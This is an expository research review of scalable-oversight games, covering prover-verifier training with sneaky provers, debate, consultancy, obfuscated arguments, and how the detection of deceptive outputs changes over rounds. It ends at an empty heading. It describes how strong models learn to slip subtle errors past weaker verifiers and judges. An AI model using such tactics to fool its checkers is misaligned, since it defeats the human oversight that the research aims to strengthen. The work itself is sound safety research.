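# How sneaky provers and dishonest debaters change over training rounds

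## The games, the players and how detection is measured

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard or too long for the supervisor to check unaided. The usual way to fit a language model to human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that sound truthful but may not be.

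Some of the proposed remedies train a strong model to argue for wrong answers, or at least let it learn to, in front of a weaker model that has to catch it. The reasoning is that every checker has blind spots, and a strong model trained for the checker's approval will tend to find them whether or not anyone intended it to. Running that search on purpose, on problems with known answers, exposes the blind spots early and produces examples for training the checker. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes adding wrong solutions that fooled the checker to its next training set, so that the old trick stops working and the deceiving model has to find another. Whether it then runs out of tricks or finds subtler ones is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on which game the models play and what the experimenters count.

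### The prover–verifier game

Prover-verifier games take their name from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a training game between two neural networks. The prover always argues for the answer "yes", whether or not it is correct. For example, the question might be whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier inspects that spot. If there is no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, and a good verifier rejects it.

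Two properties define success. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier that the answer is "yes" when it is. Soundness means that no prover can do so when the answer is "no". Since soundness is a claim about every possible prover, testing it means searching for the one most able to mislead the verifier.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind OpenAI's summary, extended the game to school mathematics problems, which have many possible wrong answers. It also split the prover into two roles, helpful and sneaky. One large model plays both, and the prompt sets which one it plays. Both roles earn reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect. The verifier is a much smaller model that scores one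 solution at a time. Reference answers determine which solutions are correct, so this version of the game needs labelled problems.

The exact reward affects how the sneaky side develops. In the variant that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues, the training program subtracts the mean score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role from each solution's score. A solution below the mean gets a reward of −1 whether or not it is correct. A solution above the mean is rewarded by the difference if its correctness fits the role and penalized by the same amount if it does not. A sneaky prover is therefore penalized for writing a persuasive correct solution.

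To avoid the right answer, a model must more or less solve the problem first. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes this requirement by giving the sneaky player the correct answer. It also has one fixed model solve the problem and a second model rewrite the solution in a checkable form, either faithfully or sneakily.

### Debate and consultancy

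Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game with two strong players and a human judge. Both players see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the line of argument the players chose to dispute, not every consideration about holidays. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

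No player has to lie in the original game, but many later experiments assign each debater an answer to defend, and the dishonest debater is the one given the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the short story that the question is about, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses the same material.

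*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a different game, in which a proposer writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic criticises it. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model takes the rater's place.) A weaker model judges the exchange eight times. The proposer's reward is *r*, the share of the eight votes that accept the solution, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. Neither player is assigned a dishonest role, but both can be rewarded for deceiving the judge. The proposer gains when the judge accepts a wrong solution, and the critic gains when it rejects a correct one.

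Researchers measure what the opponent contributes to debate by comparing it with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues to the judge for one of two answers, which is the wrong one in half the cases. They intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater judges one unreliable expert who knows more, and the dishonesty that might go unnoticed in ordinary training is made explicit. Arnesen and colleagues added a stricter comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but neither advocate has seen the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from rebuttal. Kirchner and colleagues note that the prover–verifier game is closer to consultancy than to debate, because the verifier never sees the helpful and sneaky solutions together.

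### Rounds, steps and n

A statement such as "the deceiver got better with training" can refer to three quite different scales.

A round is one full cycle in which the verifier trains and then the prover does. Kirchner and colleagues return both models to their starting weights at the beginning of every round. Only the verifier's training data change, as solutions from earlier provers join the mixture. The sneaky prover of round 5 is thus no veteran of four earlier contests. It is a fresh copy facing a better-prepared verifier, and if its errors look subtler, that reflects what this verifier still lets through. Kim and Lee reset their models in the same way but weight the mixture towards recent rounds, doubling the weight with each one, while Kirchner and colleagues give every earlier round an equal share. (Many debate papers also use "round" for one exchange inside a single debate. "Turn"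 is the safer word for that.)

A step is one update of a model's weights during reinforcement learning. Unlike rounds, steps accumulate in the same model. One run contains hundreds or thousands of steps, and researchers save checkpoints to compare earlier and later versions of a player.

The last scale involves no training at all. In best-of-*n*, a model produces *n* outputs and the experimenter keeps the one that the judge, or a model standing in for the judge, scores highest. A larger *n* means stronger selection for persuasiveness. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that used the method in 2026 as a cheap stand-in for debate training, computes its effect directly. If an output ranks *k*-th from the bottom in a pool of *N*, the chance that best-of-*n* selects it is

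$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

In a pool of 50 outputs, the most persuasive one has a 2% chance of selection at *n* = 1 and about 18% at *n* = 10. The group sets *n* for the proposer and a separate *m* for the critic, so it can strengthen one player without changing the other, which is awkward when both share weights. But selection can only find outputs that the model already produces occasionally. It also works on each question separately, so it cannot develop a trick that fools the judge across questions.

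### Checkers that learn and checkers that stay fixed

Prover–verifier training retrains the verifier between rounds, but most debate experiments keep the judge fixed. Kenton and colleagues freeze their judge for the whole run to imitate a future in which a previous-generation model supervises its successor's training. Arnesen and colleagues tune a judge on human verdicts, then hold it fixed while the debaters learn. One exception is a 2023 debate project at Anthropic, which trained judges as well as debaters.

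The verifier is also frozen during the prover's half of each round, so a sneaky prover is then in the same position as a player trained against a frozen judge. Its target is fixed, and its scores should rise. The prover–verifier game then retrains the verifier to correct its errors. A frozen judge gets no such retraining, so if it stays accurate through a long run, something else must be protecting it, such as an opponent who points out the errors.

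### What the studies measure

Kirchner and colleagues call the score that the verifier gives a solution its convincingness. Raw scores from different rounds are hard to compare because each round trains a new verifier. The training teaches it to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones on the same problem, and only weakly keeps the scores centred on zero. The informative measure is the gap between the scores that the same verifier gives to the sneaky prover's wrong solutions and to the helpful prover's right ones.

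Steps to exploit measures how much training deception takes. Kirchner and colleagues count the training steps until 95% of the sneaky prover's solutions are wrong and those wrong solutions score, on average, as high as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round. For an attacker that they reward only for convincingness and assign no role, they stop counting when its accuracy drops below 20%. A rising count means that deception takes more training, but it doesn't measure whether a person would spot the errors in the convincing solutions.

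Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. In a debate with two assigned sides and a forced choice, it doubles as a measure of deception. One answer is right, each debater defends one, and the judge must pick, so the judge is right exactly when the honest debater wins:

$$\text{judge accuracy} = 1 - \text{win rate of the dishonest debater}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the share of debates that dishonest debaters win falls from 30% to 25%. This could be because they became worse at deceiving or because their opponents became better at exposing them. Khan and colleagues compute accuracy on matches between two copies of the same model, so both sides are equally skilled. Measuring persuasiveness requires different opponents, because a model playing its own copy necessarily wins half the time.

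The identity already fails in consultancy. If the judge sides with honest consultants in a share *c* of cases and with dishonest ones in a share *w*, accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *w*)/2. If training raises both *c* and *w* by 15 percentage points, accuracy does not change, even though dishonest consultants win more often.

Open-ended proposals loosen the link further. Nothing fixes the share of wrong proposals at one half, and a critic's victory over a wrong proposal is no deception at all. The judge can now err by false acceptance, passing a wrong proposal, or by false rejection, turning down a correct one. If a share *p* of proposals is correct, then

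$$\text{judge accuracy} = 1-(1-p)\times\text{false acceptance rate}-p\times\text{false rejection rate}.$$

Studies measure different terms of this sum. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) uses false acceptances of wrong answers as its outcome measure. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports the judge's pass rate, the true accuracy of the answers, the gap between those two, and the false acceptance rate.

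Kenton and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four possible outcomes. Write TP for correct proposals accepted, FN for correct ones rejected, FP for wrong ones accepted and TN for wrong ones rejected. The formula also needs four totals: how many proposals the judge accepts, how many it rejects, how many are correct and how many are wrong. Then

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{\text{TP}\times\text{TN}-\text{FP}\times\text{FN}}{\sqrt{\text{accepted}\times\text{correct}\times\text{wrong}\times\text{rejected}}}.$$

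According to *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI models, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 for a judge that is always wrong to +1 for a perfect one, and is near 0 for random guessing. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it because accuracy can be misleadingly high when one class is much larger than the other, whereas a high MCC requires good results in all four cells of the confusion matrix.

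### An invented example: 100 proposals

Suppose a proposer submits 100 solutions, 70 of them correct. The figures below are made up, and the number of correct solutions stays at 70 so that only the judge's verdicts change.

| Situation | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 63 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 84% | 0.61 |
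| Proposer has learned to fool the judge | 68 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Critic has learned to fool the judge | 28 | 42 | 2 | 28 | 56% | 0.33 |

For the opening situation, the MCC is (63 × 21 − 9 × 7) / √(72 × 70 × 30 × 28), or 1,260 / 2,058.

The deceptive proposer raises total acceptances from 72 to 92 and the false acceptance rate from 30% to 80%. The deceptive critic lowers total acceptances to 30 and raises false rejections from 10% to 60% of correct solutions. False acceptances also fall to 7%, so an experimenter who tracked only that rate would mistake the critic's success for an improvement in the judge.

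Accuracy and MCC also rank the two outcomes differently. A judge that accepted everything would score 70% here, so the 74% left after the proposer's training is barely better than having no judge. (The MCC of such a judge is undefined, because it rejects nothing and the denominator is zero.) The judge fooled by the critic scores even lower, at 56%, but it accepts 40% of correct solutions and only 7% of wrong ones, so it can still partly tell them apart. The gap between pass rate and true accuracy starts at only 2 points, even though the judge makes 16 mistakes, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel.

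MCC can also mislead, because it can fall when the proposer improves during training even if the judge is no easier to fool. If the judge keeps its initial error rates of 30% and 10% but 90 of the 100 solutions are correct, accuracy rises to 88% and MCC drops to 0.49. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in practice as a fall in the judge's MCC over training steps, so interpreting a falling curve also requires the proposer's true accuracy and the two error rates.

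## What the theory promises about equilibrium and what it leaves out about the path

Most of the theory about these games concerns equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits first, knowing that the other will then reply as well as it can. Proofs about either kind describe where training could settle. There are far fewer proofs about the path there, which experimenters track by plotting curves over rounds or steps.

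### Why honesty should win a debate

Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, they hope that both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, and that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small corrections, can get close to such an equilibrium. They prove an idealised version of the claim about equilibrium and leave the claim about training open.

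The proof assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. A judge who can do only quick calculations can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes up to some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If Alice gives a false total, she always loses, as long as Bob knows at every stage which half contains the error.

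Irving and colleagues also tried a small game with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a fixed image classifier, saw only six pixels, which an honest player and a liar took turns to reveal. Given six random pixels instead, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar did not. A search program with full access to the judge chose the moves, so the results approximate perfect play and involved no learning by the debaters.

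### Who commits first

In the prover–verifier game, the equilibrium depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues compared eight orderings, which differ in who picks a strategy first and when the players see the problem.

| Order of play | Orderings | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits, then prover; the verifier has not yet seen the problem | 2 | Exactly the complete and sound protocols |
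| Both commit at once, then see the problem | 1 | Complete and sound protocols, but also useless ones |
| Prover commits, then verifier, then both see the problem | 1 | The prover's messages carry no information |
| Verifier sees the problem before committing | 4 | The verifier needs no proof |

In the last case, when the problem's answer is no, the verifier can adopt the strategy "always answer no", which works perfectly there but is worthless for any other problem. When the prover commits first, anything its messages reveal helps the verifier reject false claims, so its best policy is to reveal nothing, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". With simultaneous moves, the players can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover and a prover that sends nothing useful, because neither gains by changing alone.

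Anil and colleagues also proved where training leads in one very small game. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and wants the verifier to answer 1. It can send the token "1" only when the bit is 1, the token "0" only when the bit is 0, and several meaningless tokens at any time. If both players learn simultaneously by gradient descent with reasonable learning rates, and every token starts with some chance of use, they converge on the right protocol, in which the verifier answers 1 only when it receives the token "1". If the prover leads, it ends up sending only meaningless tokens.

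They then trained networks on this game and on the search for a coloured plus sign. To test soundness, they froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or tuned its messages directly to win acceptance. The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, was 1.0 in every test but one, where it was 0.99. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every false claim. These results are good evidence of robustness in tasks where a simple, perfect check exists and the verifier can learn it.

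### The theorem about sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar result for a game with helpful and sneaky provers. Let *h*(*x*) be the helpful prover's solution to problem *x* and *s*(*x*) the sneaky prover's. The verifier gives a solution *z* a score *v*(*x*, *z*) between 0 and 1, and *c*(*x*, *z*) is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In this notation, completeness requires that, for every problem,

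$$c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1.$$

Soundness requires that, for every problem and every possible prover *s′*,

$$c(x,s'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,s'(x)) = 0.$$

The verifier's loss is zero only if its score equals *c* for both provers' solutions to every problem. A prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*) depends on the score *v* and on *q*, which is 1 if the solution's correctness fits the prover's role and 0 otherwise. The reward must be higher for any solution that fits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the score. By Theorem 1, a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

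The proof starts with a verifier and a helpful prover that have both properties, and a sneaky prover that may write any wrong solutions. The helpful prover gets the maximum reward, *r*(1, 1). The sneaky prover gets *r*(0, 1) and can't do better, since every other wrong solution also scores 0 and a correct one would not fit its role. The verifier's loss is zero. None of the three can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. In it, the sneaky prover gets the same reward for an obvious error as for a subtle one, and subtle errors bring a higher reward only while the verifier still misses some of them.

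For the converse, suppose the players are at an equilibrium where the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier scored one of the helpful prover's correct solutions below 1, the loss would not be zero. Completeness must therefore hold. If soundness failed, some wrong solution to a problem would score above 0. Because the loss is zero, the sneaky prover's current solution to that problem is either wrong with a score of 0 or correct with a score of 1. In both cases, it would earn more by switching to the wrong solution that scores above 0, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

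The converse holds only if a perfect verifier is available, because otherwise a verifier that leads can end up with nonzero loss. Suppose the verifier is so limited that it can only give every solution a score of 0.5. If the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the sneaky prover writes wrong ones, no player can do better, so this is an equilibrium, yet neither property holds. The theorem therefore assumes a perfect verifier, but it is uncertain whether a small model can perfectly check a much larger one.

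The proof also lets the provers use any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, so a prover can produce any solution and can change its answer to one problem without affecting the rest. Neural networks can do neither reliably. If the sneaky network never finds the wrong solution that would fool the verifier, training can settle down even though the verifier is still vulnerable to it. A plateau in detection is therefore weak evidence of soundness, since a stronger prover or a longer run may find that solution later.

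Training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this for neural networks and aim for an approximate, local equilibrium instead. Their most successful reward breaks the theorem's conditions, because its flat penalty for below-average scores also applies to solutions that fit the prover's role. Training went less well with a reward that followed the conditions more closely.

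### One message or a conversation

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, object that the good equilibria of Anil and colleagues' single-message protocol depend on a verifier that never accepts a false claim. This limits the game to problems in NP, whose "yes" answers come with a certificate that is quick to check. Classical interactive proofs can handle far more problems, partly because they tolerate a small chance of error.

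Once the verifier may err, equilibria no longer match valid proofs. Hammond and Adam-Day show this with a game that has only four possible inputs. If one input whose answer is "yes" is common enough, a verifier at equilibrium minimises its average loss by outputting "yes" so often that its verdicts no longer separate true claims from false ones, which makes it easy to fool.

Their alternative lets the verifier ask questions over several turns and trains both players on the worst case instead of the average. They prove that the approximate equilibria of this game, with the verifier leading, are exactly the valid proof systems. A second version adds another prover that cannot communicate with the first, so that the verifier can cross-examine them. Other versions add a zero-knowledge condition, under which the verifier learns nothing except the answer. These equilibria are hard to find because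 the worst case is difficult to estimate from a finite sample, and because the verifier has to anticipate how the prover will adapt to each change the verifier makes.

Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments used simpler training methods than their theory recommends. In one, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. It became nearly perfect when it could exchange several messages with the prover, while the single-message game, debate and the two-prover version brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, which has an easy interactive solution in which the verifier picks a point in one graph and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other.

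In the other experiment, GPT-4o argued to the smaller GPT-4o-mini about whether Python programs met their specifications, over eight rounds of fine-tuning. All the protocols modestly beat a verifier trained alone, and the two new multi-turn protocols gained most, about 11%. Because training kept only transcripts with correct verdicts, the verifiers in debate and those working alone, which already accepted too few programs, came to accept even fewer. Replacing the verdict with the true label in some transcripts largely fixed this. The experiment measured the verifiers' accuracy but not whether the provers' deceptions became harder to spot.

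### Flaws that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because Bob always knows which half contains the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when he doesn't. In her example, a large number is the product of two secret primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. A fast test tells both players that the number is not prime, so both know that one of her assertions is false. But Bob would have to factor the number to find out which one, and no efficient method is known.

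If Alice splits her claim into *q* parts at each of *d* levels and only one part is false each time, Bob's chance of guessing his way down to the flaw is 1/*q*<sup>*d*</sup>, or one in a thousand with ten parts and three levels. Early in training, a dishonest debater may make mistakes that its opponent can point to. If it later discovers arguments like Alice's, further training may not help the opponent, because both debaters may be unable to learn to find the flaw. Stronger dishonest debaters would then be harder to catch, even with equally strong opponents. Barnes had seen such arguments arise in experiments.

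*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offered an early remedy: protocols in which the honest player has to simulate only a polynomial number of steps instead of an exponential number. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which gives up the advantage of focusing on one disputed point.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restored the zooming. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. If one part in *q* is false and neither player knows which, Bob gives each part a 1/*q* chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where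 his estimate is off by only 1/*q*, so an argument whose flaw nobody can locate now earns her almost nothing.

Some honest arguments now lose as well. Bob can defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts slightly, unless the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities barely affect the conclusion. Stability has a number, ρ: if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε. Take the claim that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. To overturn it, a quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and a revision of July 2026 repairs the main theorem.)

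The guarantee is again a Stackelberg equilibrium, but this time Alice leads. For any fixed strategy of hers, Bob has a strategy that limits her gains from lying, though it may depend on hers. The computation he needs also grows with the number of parts, *q*, by a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is about a billion for ten parts. Alice's strategy keeps changing during training, so an estimator that would beat an earlier version of her may lose to the current one.

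*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence for the same class of problems. Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of its parts at random, with suitable weights, to dispute further. Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the studies support the drug when most do not. At least a quarter of the studies she counts as supportive are not, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of these. If she instead claims that 50 of 99 studies support it, a single mistake would overturn her majority, and Bob wins by pointing that out. Honesty is now a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the opponent does) on every question, not just on average.

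This should make training easier, as Li and colleagues expect, although their results are proofs and not training runs. Bob still needs many debates about the same claim to catch a lie reliably, because over *d* levels his guaranteed chance of catching one in a single debate is 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, or 1 in 64 for ρ = 4 and three levels. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers.

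### Many routes to one resting point

All these results allow for a period in which deception becomes harder to detect. A game that the verifier leads should even produce such a period, because the prover's task is to find the best reply to the current verifier.

Suppose a verifier catches 80% of arithmetic slips, 50% of misread questions and 20% of false assumptions. A sneaky prover that starts with slips is caught 80% of the time. As it learns to use false assumptions instead, the detection rate falls to 20%. Retraining raises the verifier's detection rate for false assumptions to 95%, so the prover switches to misread questions, which are caught 50% of the time. A second retraining raises that rate to 95% too, and the prover returns to slips, at 80%. After a third, the verifier catches 95% of every kind of error. The verifier ends up far better than it began, but the detection rate stays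 at or below the initial 80% until the third retraining.

Training might never settle into an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget through lack of practice how to expose lies, and then lose to a player that has gone back to lying. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this, but they know of no theory that guarantees stable convergence. They are also unsure whether players near but not at equilibrium would be honest. Anil and colleagues warn against deploying these systems before they reach equilibrium.

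Anyone who bases a safety argument on debate therefore has to show that training converges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a model is safe, and it makes convergence an explicit requirement. Honesty must be the best strategy for debaters with realistic computing limits, so that training can reach it. A short training run is poor evidence of convergence. If each retraining erased what the imaginary verifier had learned in the previous one, its detection rates would begin with the same 80%, 20% and 50%, but would then alternate between 20% and 50% for as long as training continued.

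## Prover–verifier training round by round

Kirchner and colleagues keep the errors of earlier provers in the verifier's training data so that each retraining doesn't erase what the verifier learned in the previous one. Their 2024 experiment uses problems that are easy by current standards, but several later studies build on its design, and few of them report results for as many rounds.

### One round from start to finish

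The prover and verifier work on grade-school word problems with a single numerical answer. Kirchner and colleagues took a public collection of such problems, added about 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated, and split the total randomly in half. The verifier trains on one half and the prover on the other. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family and start with light training on mathematical text. In the main run, the verifier used a thousandth as much pretraining compute as the prover.

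Each round then goes as follows.

1. Both models return to their starting weights.
2. The experimenters assemble solutions to the verifier's problems. In round 0, these all come from the untrained prover, which sees a few worked examples in its prompt. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace part of this set. Each prover contributes as many correct solutions as incorrect ones. The number of solutions per problem never grows, so an old trick stays in the mixture but takes up less of it as rounds go by.
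3. The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect.
4. The prover trains on the other half of the problems. For each problem, chance decides whether it plays the helpful or the sneaky role, and only the prompt tells it which. The sneaky prompt announces a "dishonest mode" and asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, with no hint that the flaw is there.
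5. In the main run, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Other runs last for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps. The new prover's solutions then join the pool for the next verifier.

Let *V*(*x*, *z*) be the score that the verifier gives to solution *z* of problem *x*. For a correct solution *z*⁺ and an incorrect one *z*⁻, the verifier's training minimises

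$$-\log \sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)+\lambda V(x,z)^2,$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term is 0.69 if the two solutions score the same and 0.13 if the correct one scores two points higher. The second term, with a small weight λ, stops all the scores from drifting up or down together.

The prover trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. A small penalty also discourages the prover from moving far from its starting point.

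### Three ways to reward a prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards that balance being convincing against playing the assigned role in different ways. A helpful prover's role is to write correct solutions, and a sneaky prover's role is to write wrong ones.

The signed relative convincingness (SRC) reward is the successful variant described earlier. With *V*′ for a solution's score minus the mean of its batch, it is

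$$R_{\text{SRC}}=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) reward puts the role first:

$$R_{\text{CGC}}=\begin{cases}V & \text{if the solution fits the role}\\ -2 & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The value −2 is lower than practically any score the verifier gives. The third reward is simply *V*, so the prover has no role and only has to convince. This resembles ordinary RLHF, in which a model trains to please a learned scorer, and Kirchner and colleagues call repeated training of this kind "iterative goodharting". (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

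An invented batch of four sneaky solutions shows how the rewards differ. Their mean score is 0.5.

| Sneaky prover's solution | Score | SRC | CGC | Convincingness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and very convincing | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and fairly convincing | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and crude | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three rewards rank a convincing error highest, but they differ in what they rank second. Under SRC, a correct solution scores higher than either of the weak errors, so a sneaky prover gains nothing from a wrong answer until it can make that answer convincing. CGC scores even a crude error above a correct solution, so the prover improves fastest by first getting answers wrong and then working on their presentation.

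### The main run

Within every round of the SRC run, the verifier's scores for both the helpful and the sneaky prover rose steadily. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose too, but fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shares its weights with the sneaky prover, which was by then learning to give wrong solutions. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

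Kirchner and colleagues show that the sneaky prover's accuracy took more steps to fall below 10% as the rounds progressed. Since both the prover and the verifier start afresh each round, the delay must come from the verifier's new training data. The pattern was much the same for verifiers with between 1/1,000 and about 1/60 of the prover's compute, and for models without the initial training on mathematics.

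The result from the main run should be discounted somewhat, however, because the experimenters tuned the share of each earlier round in the verifier's training data according to whether robustness increased over the rounds. They did this for one verifier size, 1/1,000, with the SRC reward, and used the same shares for other sizes and for CGC. A rising curve in the tuned setting is therefore partly due to selection. Curves from the other settings are better evidence, although a failure to rise there could also be due to the lack of tuning.

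### Attacks by provers that are only sneaky

The helpful and sneaky provers share weights, so the helpful role may hold the sneaky one back, and a rising step count doesn't necessarily mean that the verifier has improved. Kirchner and colleagues therefore attacked the verifiers from five rounds with separate provers that had no helpful role. One attacker was trained with the SRC reward, one with CGC and one for convincingness alone. The last two also test whether the verifier is robust to deceivers trained differently from those in its training data.

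All three attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When verifiers had 1/100 of the prover's compute, attacks succeeded in round 0, but none succeeded within 8,000 steps in later rounds. The SRC attacker and the one rewarded only for convincingness could exploit verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute until round 4.

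This test is the strongest evidence that retraining made deception harder, because it removes the shared weights and varies the attackers' rewards. But it measures how much effort deception takes, and a verifier that withstands 8,000 steps may not withstand 80,000. The attackers also saw only the verifier's scores. Kirchner and colleagues say a fuller test would include attacks that use the verifier's internal workings, as well as established attacks on language models that don't need that access.

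The experimenters also tested the verifiers without further training, by measuring how often the verifier picks a correct solution in best-of-*n* selection. This rate would rise over the rounds even with a useless verifier, because the helpful prover gets more problems right. To prevent this, they sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem and built each set from *n*/2 correct and *n*/2 incorrect ones, so that a verifier choosing at random would be right half the time.

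In this balanced test, later pairs of verifier and helpful prover did better than earlier ones. This is limited evidence about sneaky provers for two reasons. The wrong solutions are the helpful prover's unintentional mistakes. Also, each verifier judges the prover from its own round, so the improvement could come from a better verifier or from a prover whose mistakes are easier to see.

### Verifiers that are too small or too large

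The pattern did not hold at either end of the size range. A verifier with 1/10,000 of the prover's compute was too weak to steer the training, which became unstable and produced poor provers. One problem from this run was to find the age of a girl's father, which is 45. The prover's solution opens with many sentences about introducing useful notation to explain useful concepts. It then multiplies 3 by 5 to get 190 dollars and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". Text like this can become common when the verifier cannot follow an argument and bases its scores on something else.

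Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became good at the problems, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They acknowledge that better settings might have made training work at both extremes of verifier size.

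When provers were trained for convincingness alone, each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, when it was clearly exploiting the verifier. Solutions from all stages of its training then went into the next verifier's data. Provers generally took more steps to fall below 20% accuracy in later rounds, though the number sometimes dropped when the verifier had 1/1,000 of the prover's compute. Verifiers with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute again benefited most, while those with 1/1,000 or less and those as large as the prover benefited less.

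The robustness did not always carry over to other attackers. Verifiers from the convincingness-only scheme improved against separate SRC and CGC provers in some rounds but not in others, so learning to resist one kind of deceiver may not make a verifier hard to fool in general.

### When deception became faster

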